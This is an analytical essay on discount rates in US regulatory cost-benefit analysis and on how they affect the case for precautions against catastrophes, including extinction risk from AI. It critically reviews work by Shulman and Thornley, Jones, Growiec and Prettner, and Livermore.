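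The critics are right that 30 years of bond yields cannot settle the rate for the next two centuries, but that uncertainty is a reason to lower the rate for distant years. If 2, 3 and 4 percent are equally likely, the average present value of the $100 billion loss is $738 million, which is equivalent to using a single rate of about 2.5 percent. That rate is below Cordes's default, and it would fall further at longer horizons. Cordes's better objection is that the shape of the declining schedule depends heavily on assumptions that OMB did little to justify.

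### The repeal

In January 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 text. OMB did so in February. By then the 2023 text had applied to proposed rules for about a year and to most final rules for less than two months. EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports a legal objection to the repeal under the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which governs OMB's guidance on costs and benefits.

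The same order set up a budget for regulatory costs, with its own accounting rules. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* uses a discount rate of 7 percent and assumes by default that every rule lasts forever. A rule that costs $200 million a year therefore has a present cost of $2.9 billion, while a one-off saving of $200 million counts as $14 million a year. OIRA defends using a single rate on the grounds that the budget compares costs with savings, and either may come first, so a high rate does not systematically favour one over the other.

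That is a fair answer about the rate, but the greater problem for precautions is that the budget leaves out benefits. Whatever the discount rate, only the cost of a rule that prevented a catastrophe would count in the budget, unless the rule qualified for an exemption. Agencies must still prepare an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of each major rule, using discount rates of 3 and 7 percent.

The 2003 text remained in force in 2026. In March OMB updated the rates in a related document, Circular A-94, but OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) states that the new rates do not apply to regulatory analysis. In October Leiserson's *Reforming regulation* proposed exempting tax and benefit rules from formal cost-benefit analysis, which would leave the treatment of catastrophes unchanged.

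### A zero rate for irreversible harm

The most detailed proposals for bringing catastrophes into this system come from the Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law and AI. Phillips-Robins's proposed amendment to Circular A-4, published in 2022, concerns uncertainty more than discounting. It would require agencies to quantify extreme risks, allow for fat tails and add a justification in words. It also distinguishes rules meant to reduce a catastrophic risk from rules with another purpose that might affect one. An agency should not have to give implausibly exact estimates before taking a precaution, but it should have to examine the risk before taking a dangerous step.

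Winter and colleagues, who also wrote for the institute, asked OMB to go further in their comment on the 2023 draft. They proposed a minimum time frame for every analysis, and definitions of "important" and "likely" effects that clearly covered catastrophes of very low probability. A minimum time frame would stop agencies from leaving out the far future, but it would have little effect without a low discount rate. If a rule brings the same benefit every year forever, benefits after the first century make up 14 percent of the total present value at a 2 percent rate, and about 0.1 percent at 7 percent.

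They also wanted agencies to show routinely how costs and benefits fall on different groups, including future generations. OMB let agencies decide when to do this and which groups to include. Showing the split would let officials see how much of the harm falls on people not yet born, but weighting the groups by income could count against future generations. The 2023 text allowed agencies to give less weight to dollars going to richer people, again using 1.4 for η. If incomes grow at 2 percent a year, people in 200 years will be 52 times as rich as we are, and a dollar of benefit to them would count for about a 250th of a dollar today, before any discounting.

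Their boldest suggestion was a discount rate of zero for rules that involve irreversible harm. They argue that a resource is worth more now than later because its owner can invest it and end up with more. Nobody can invest a resource once it is destroyed, so they conclude that its value stays constant over time.

An irreversible harm does not justify a zero discount rate, because the money that would pay for preventing it can still earn a return elsewhere. Irreplaceable things also change in value. A wilderness may become more precious as people grow richer, while a mineral may become worthless once engineers find a substitute. The analyst should estimate that change in value and then discount as usual. A zero rate gives the right answer only if the value of the lost resource grows at the discount rate, for example if both are 2 percent a year.

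A zero rate is also hard to apply consistently. If an agency uses it for costs as well as harm, a precaution that costs $1 a year forever has an infinite cost, so no finite benefit can justify it. If the agency uses it only for harm, it faces Sunstein and Rowell's paradox, in which waiting another year always looks better than acting.

Winter and colleagues say they want a zero rate only in a narrow set of cases, but those cases include any rule that changes the probability of an irreversible harm. Every death is irreversible, so this would cover most health and safety regulation. It would be better to reserve a very low rate for human extinction, where most of the reasons for discounting fail. Those reasons still hold for a lost species or an exhausted mine.

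They also mistakenly praise the allowance for disasters in the British discount rate as a form of risk aversion. It has the opposite effect, because the rate rises when the future looks more dangerous, and a higher rate makes distant benefits worth less. Adding 0.1 percentage points to the allowance cuts the value of a benefit 200 years away by 18 percent.

### When no agency proposes a rule

Changing the discount rate affects a precaution only after an agency has decided to propose it. Livermore's *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), another paper for the Legal Priorities Project, therefore argues that institutions matter more than method. OIRA reviews the rules agencies bring to it, but nobody routinely analyses agencies' decisions to do nothing. Phillips-Robins noted in 2022 that no public regulatory analysis had tried to value preventing a pandemic, a bioterrorist attack or harm from a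 hostile AI system. The discount rate cannot have been the reason for rejecting precautions that nobody had analysed.

Reviewing only proposed rules is not enough, because agencies do not always try to regulate as much as they can. The economist William Niskanen argued that agency heads seek ever larger budgets and powers, but Livermore replies that their pay barely depends on the size of their budgets, and that some appointees want to shrink the agencies they run. The law also makes inaction easier. An agency that issues a rule must collect evidence, answer public comments and defend itself in court, but courts rarely force an agency to act.

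Catastrophic risks are especially easy to neglect because they often fall outside any one agency's responsibilities, and because most of the people they threaten live abroad or in the future and cannot vote. Livermore gives the example of an asteroid strike with a one in a million chance each year, which is negligible over any politician's career but comes to about 5 percent over 50,000 years.

Livermore proposes a Catastrophic Risk Review, in which OIRA would lead a government-wide search for precautions whose benefits exceed their costs. The president would order the review, several agencies would help run it, and the public could comment. It could recommend research funding or new laws as well as regulations. After clearing the backlog of neglected risks, OIRA would repeat the review from time to time. Livermore insists that Congress would have to provide extra money, since OIRA is already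 overstretched.

OIRA has taken the initiative before. Under George W. Bush, it sent agencies a dozen public "prompt letters" suggesting action, including one urging the Food and Drug Administration to proceed with labels for trans fats. Under Barack Obama, when Sunstein ran OIRA, agencies reviewed their existing rules and found several hundred changes expected to save billions of dollars. Phillips-Robins would give agencies more of the work. Each agency with relevant responsibilities would send OIRA a yearly plan with expert estimates of the risks and proposals for reducing them. Non-binding principles would encourage agencies to keep a register of risks and not to dismiss one merely because its probability fell below an arbitrary threshold. The principles would cover decisions outside rulemaking, such as whether to fund research on dangerous pathogens.

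Livermore asserts that many available precautions would pass a cost-benefit test even under existing methods. He offers no calculations, but he is probably right about hazards that could strike in any year. Suppose a quadrillion-dollar disaster has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. A programme that cut the risk by 1 percent would be worth $1 billion a year, and the discount rate would hardly matter because each year's spending reduces that year's risk. Getting such a programme proposed is therefore more important than revising Circular A-4.

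His claim fails for harm in the distant future. A Catastrophic Risk Review of the disaster 200 years away would have to use some discount rate. At 7 percent, eliminating the risk would be worth $133,000, so the improved institutions would formally recommend doing nothing.

The Review would also depend on a politician with the same incentives that Livermore blames for the neglect. He concedes that the prompt letters and the review of existing rules both partly served the political needs of the presidents who backed them. A later president could cancel the Review by executive order, as one did with the 2 percent rate. A statute is harder to undo. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which became law a few months after Livermore's paper, does part of the Review's job by requiring the Secretary of Homeland Security to submit a detailed assessment of catastrophic and existential risks.

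## What discounting implies for precautions against AI

The discount rate matters much less for AI than for a disaster 200 years away, because an AI catastrophe could come soon. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that the median forecast on the prediction website Metaculus in April 2026 was that AI able to do every economically valuable task better than people would arrive in 2032. Other forecasts it cites are as early as 2027. Such an AI might not harm anyone, but suppose it killed everyone. Preventing deaths three years away is worth 13 percent less at a 7 percent discount rate than at 2 percent. The difference is 38 percent for deaths ten years away, and it reaches half only for deaths more than 14 years away.

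The discount rate has more effect on the value of the people who would have been born after the disaster than on the value of those alive when it happens. A steady population of 8 billion, with people living for 75 years, would have about 107 million births a year. Discounted to the date of the disaster, those future people count as 5.3 billion lives at 2 percent and 1.5 billion at 7 percent. When they are included, raising the rate from 2 to 7 percent cuts the present value of the loss from a disaster three years away by 38 percent, compared with 13 percent when only the living are counted. At 0.1 percent, they would count as 107 billion lives, and the deaths of the living would be a small part of the total.

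### What the living alone would pay

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, argue that governments should spend far more on preventing catastrophes even if they give no weight to future generations. They object that an argument based on future generations would justify extreme sacrifices by the living, which voters would reject, for tiny reductions in risk.

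They define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. They take their estimates of the chance of one over the next century from the philosopher Toby Ord: 10 percent from AI, 3 percent from engineered pandemics and 5 percent from nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe is about 17 percent over the century, or 1.85 percent per decade. An American alive today then has about a 1 percent chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

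Shulman and Thornley propose a package of precautions, including vaccine research, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and AI safety research. They estimate that it would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That reduction would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million each, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and gets the benefit only at the end of the decade. At a 7 percent discount rate, the benefit is worth $646 billion, of which $517 billion goes to Americans already alive.

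The package therefore passes at the highest rate in US guidance. It would fail only at a rate above 12 percent, or just under 10 percent if the benefits to people not yet born are left out. The weak point is the assumed risk reduction of 0.1 percentage points, which Shulman and Thornley defend mainly by saying that it is a low bar. At 7 percent, the package would fail if the reduction were less than about 0.06 points. Their best guess is 0.5 points, which would make the benefits eight times the cost. The estimate is more doubtful if the danger is near, because many of these precautions take years to build. If the catastrophe came in three years, the lack of time would weaken the case far more than the discount rate does.

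A package can also pass a cost-benefit test as a whole while some of its parts fail. AI accounts for more than half of the assumed risk, but AI research receives at most $10 billion of the budget. At a 7 percent discount rate, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000. The AI research is therefore probably better value than the package as a whole.

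The argument is weaker for smaller and poorer countries. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so the same package would bring it benefits of only $129 billion, or $65 billion if it valued each life half as highly. Britain could not justify paying $400 billion alone. Shulman and Thornley reply that countries could share the cost. That would solve the problem if they could agree, but each country would prefer the others to pay.

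They also claim that their policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one that counted every future person, because later precautions reduce the risk by less than earlier ones. In their example, there is a 10 percent chance that an engineered pathogen spreads, and a 10 percent chance that it then causes an existential catastrophe, for an overall risk of 1 percent. Safer research would halve one of these chances and early detection would halve the other. Whichever comes first removes 0.5 percentage points of risk, and the other then removes only 0.25.

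This argument is plausible for precautions that also protect the living. It works less well for refuges in which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation, since these would save hardly anyone alive today. Shulman and Thornley propose funding refuges according to how much people are willing to give on moral grounds. If Americans were willing to give $5 a year each, that would justify spending $1.65 billion a year.

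### Jones's estimate for AI

The Stanford economist Charles Jones makes a similar calculation for AI alone in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He starts from a value of $10 million a life, which implies that avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year of US output per person, about $85,000. Spread over ten years, the $100,000 comes to about 12 percent of GDP a year.

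Jones then uses a model to estimate how much is worth spending on precautions. It assumes a 1 percent chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. It also assumes that precautions can remove at most half of that risk, and that spending a year's GDP on them would remove a quarter of the risk. The model discounts the future at about 1 percent a year and gives later generations no weight.

On these assumptions, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8 percent of GDP on precautions every year for a decade. If future people equal in number to the present population are also counted, this rises to 29.5 percent. In 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best budget averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them because the risk was very small or precautions hardly worked. Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion as spending of at least 1 percent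 of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

The 15.8 percent figure is inconsistent with Jones's assumptions. Spending at that rate for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person and, in the model, lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth only $33,000. The model appears to use ten years of spending to calculate the reduction in risk, but only one year to calculate the cost. If the cost also covered ten years, even the first dollar would reduce risk by an amount worth only about 40 cents, and the best budget would be zero. The simulations use the same equation, so their average is unreliable too.

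Jones's assumption about how well precautions work is a guess, so the result doesn't show that spending on AI safety is a waste of money. The assumption implies that the first $10 billion would lower the risk by only about 1 in 800,000. Shulman and Thornley put the world's spending on catastrophic AI risk at less than $100 million a year, so some cheap and effective precautions probably remain untried. Jones's simpler calculation still gives a useful ceiling, since it finds that removing a 1 percent risk entirely would be worth up to 12 percent of GDP a year for ten years.

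Here too, the result depends more on how much the spending lowers the risk than on the discount rate. Raising the rate from 1 to 7 percent would cut the value of preventing the deaths by 44 percent, but the benefit is twelve times larger if $10 billion lowers the risk by 1 in 65,000 rather than 1 in 800,000.

### When extinction is decades away

Pure time preference matters more if AI causes extinction long after people have come to depend on it. In their paper on p(doom), first released in March 2025, Growiec and Prettner ask what share of its consumption humanity would give up, every year for ever, to avoid extinction. They assume that AI has taken over the economy and made it grow much faster, and that η is 1, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. For an extinction that is certain to happen in year T, their model reduces to

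share given up = 1 − exp(−e^(−δT) × (ln C + gT + g/δ))

Here C is today's consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to live. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that they set C at about 47,000. The term e^(−δT) reduces the loss because it comes later, and the expression in brackets is the wellbeing that extinction would destroy. The table assumes growth of 30 percent a year. Growiec and Prettner give the results for 100 years, and those for 50 years come from the same formula.

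| Pure time preference | Extinction in 50 years | Extinction in 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | almost 100 percent | almost 100 percent |
| 3 percent | almost 100 percent | 92 percent |
| 5 percent | 93 percent | 27 percent |

Pure time preference makes little difference at 50 years but a large one at 100. It also matters less when extinction is possible rather than certain and some of the risk is immediate. To remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction, people would give up 87.5 percent of consumption if pure time preference is 3 percent, and 81 percent if it is 5 percent. A further 10 percent chance of extinction 50 years later raises those shares to 94 and 85 percent.

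These sacrifices are smaller than they sound. When consumption grows by 30 percent a year, a society that gives up 92 percent of it is only about eight years behind one that gives up nothing. The shares are also upper limits, because they are what people would give up to remove the danger completely, and no known precaution can do that.

The rates in the table apply to wellbeing, so they are not comparable with those in Circular A-4, which apply to money. With pure time preference of 3 percent, growth of 30 percent and η of 1, the Ramsey formula gives a discount rate of 33 percent. At that rate, a dollar in 100 years is worth almost nothing today. People in the model would still give up most of their consumption to prevent extinction, because they would otherwise lose all later wellbeing, not a sum of money.

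### Extinction as a reason to discount

The chance of a catastrophe can be part of the discount rate. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* splits 1.5 percentage points of the British discount rate into 0.5 for pure time preference and 1 for catastrophic risk. HM Treasury's *Green Book Discount Rate Review* (2026) has since re-examined the rate.

The allowance makes sense for a road, which brings no benefit if a disaster destroys it. But it does not estimate the extinction hazard, the chance in a given year that humanity ends. At a hazard of 1 percent a year, humanity would have only a 37 percent chance of surviving a century. Shulman and Thornley's 17 percent chance of a global catastrophe over a century is equivalent to about 0.19 percent a year, and the extinction hazard would be lower still because many such catastrophes would leave survivors.

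Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, conclude that a greater danger of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it. They assume a constant hazard M, so the chance that humanity survives for t years is (1 − M)^t. Wellbeing in year t, written u(t), counts only if people are alive to enjoy it. Expected wellbeing is therefore

u(0) + (1 − M) × u(1) + (1 − M)² × u(2) + …

An annual extinction risk of M has the same effect as discounting future wellbeing at a rate of about M, even with no pure time preference. Individual deaths don't have this effect if the population is stable and people care about their descendants as much as themselves, because births replace those who die, whereas no births follow extinction. If M rises from 0.1 to 1 percent, a benefit 100 years away falls from 90 percent of its full value to 37 percent. People who learn that extinction is more likely therefore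 have less reason to build a sea wall that will last a century.

The argument doesn't apply to preventing extinction, because the derivation holds M fixed, whereas a successful precaution lowers M and so raises the value of every later year. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge an exception for precautions that people believe will work. That exception covers almost every precaution worth considering, since a precaution is worth paying for only if someone expects it to work.

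A weaker version of the paradox still holds. If wellbeing is the same every year and the rate of pure time preference is δ, the whole future is worth about 1/(δ + M) years of present wellbeing. The table shows the gain, in years of present wellbeing, from permanently lowering M when δ is 1 percent.

| Yearly hazard M | Value of the future | Gain from cutting M by a tenth | Gain from removing M |
|---|---|---|---|
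| 0.1 percent | 91 years | 0.8 years | 9 years |
| 1 percent | 50 years | 2.6 years | 50 years |
| 10 percent | 9 years | 0.9 years | 91 years |

Eliminating a hazard is worth more when the hazard is greater, which is the reverse of the paradox. But cutting the hazard by a tenth is worth less when it is 10 percent than when it is 1 percent, because the remaining 9 percent hazard will probably end humanity soon anyway. The paradox therefore applies to small reductions in a large hazard.

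The case for precaution is also stronger if AI is most dangerous for a short period. If the annual risk is 1 percent this year and 0.1 percent in every later year, avoiding this year's risk is worth 0.9 years of wellbeing. If the risk is 1 percent every year, avoiding this year's risk is worth only 0.5 years. In either case, an analyst should calculate the value of the future twice, once using the risk with the precaution and once using the risk without it.

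### The cost of delaying AI

Some precautions would slow AI down and delay its benefits. Shulman and Thornley warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people alive today of new consumer goods and cures for diseases. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 300,000 American deaths a year, about a tenth of the total. Delaying it by a year would then result in 300,000 more deaths. To prevent at least as many deaths in expectation, the delay would have to lower the chance of all 330 million Americans dying by at least 0.09 percentage points.

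The discount rate cancels out if the cures and the catastrophe would come at about the same time, but it matters if they are far apart. If the cures would start in five years and the catastrophe would come in 50, a delay would have to lower the risk by 0.22 percentage points to be worthwhile at a 2 percent discount rate, and by 1.9 points at 7 percent.

A lower discount rate can also favour taking the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner calculate the largest chance of immediate extinction worth accepting for growth of 30 percent a year instead of 1.75 percent. With η at 1, that chance is 34 percent when pure time preference is 5 percent, and 88 percent when it is 0.2 percent. A lower time preference raises the acceptable risk because the danger is immediate, while most of the benefits of growth come later.

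The value of η matters far more. With pure time preference at 3 percent, raising η from 1 to 1.5 lowers the acceptable risk from 45 percent to 0.28 percent, because extra wealth soon adds little to wellbeing. The higher value is close to the 1.4 that OMB used in 2023, and it gives a more believable answer, since few people would accept an almost even chance of extinction in return for faster growth.

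### Precautions that escape analysis

Circular A-4 covers only agency rules, so it does not require a cost-benefit analysis of the voluntary safety commitments that companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published. It also would not apply to a decision by Congress to fund safety research, or to the international agreements that Jones suggested to Gilson.

No US agency appears to have published a full regulatory impact analysis of a rule aimed at catastrophic AI risk. Phillips-Robins found none in 2022 either. This absence fits Livermore's complaint about agency inaction.

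If an agency required AI companies to undergo outside safety audits, the discount rate would hardly affect the result of its analysis. Suppose that the audits cost $1 billion a year for ten years, and that the disaster they are meant to prevent would kill all 330 million Americans in year ten, with each life valued at $10 million. The rule would break even if it lowered the chance of that disaster by 1 in 240,000 at a 7 percent discount rate, or 1 in 300,000 at 2 percent. The agency would find it much harder to show that audits reduce the risk by either amount. Estimates of AI risk rest largely on surveys and personal judgement, which opponents of the rule could challenge in public comments and in court.
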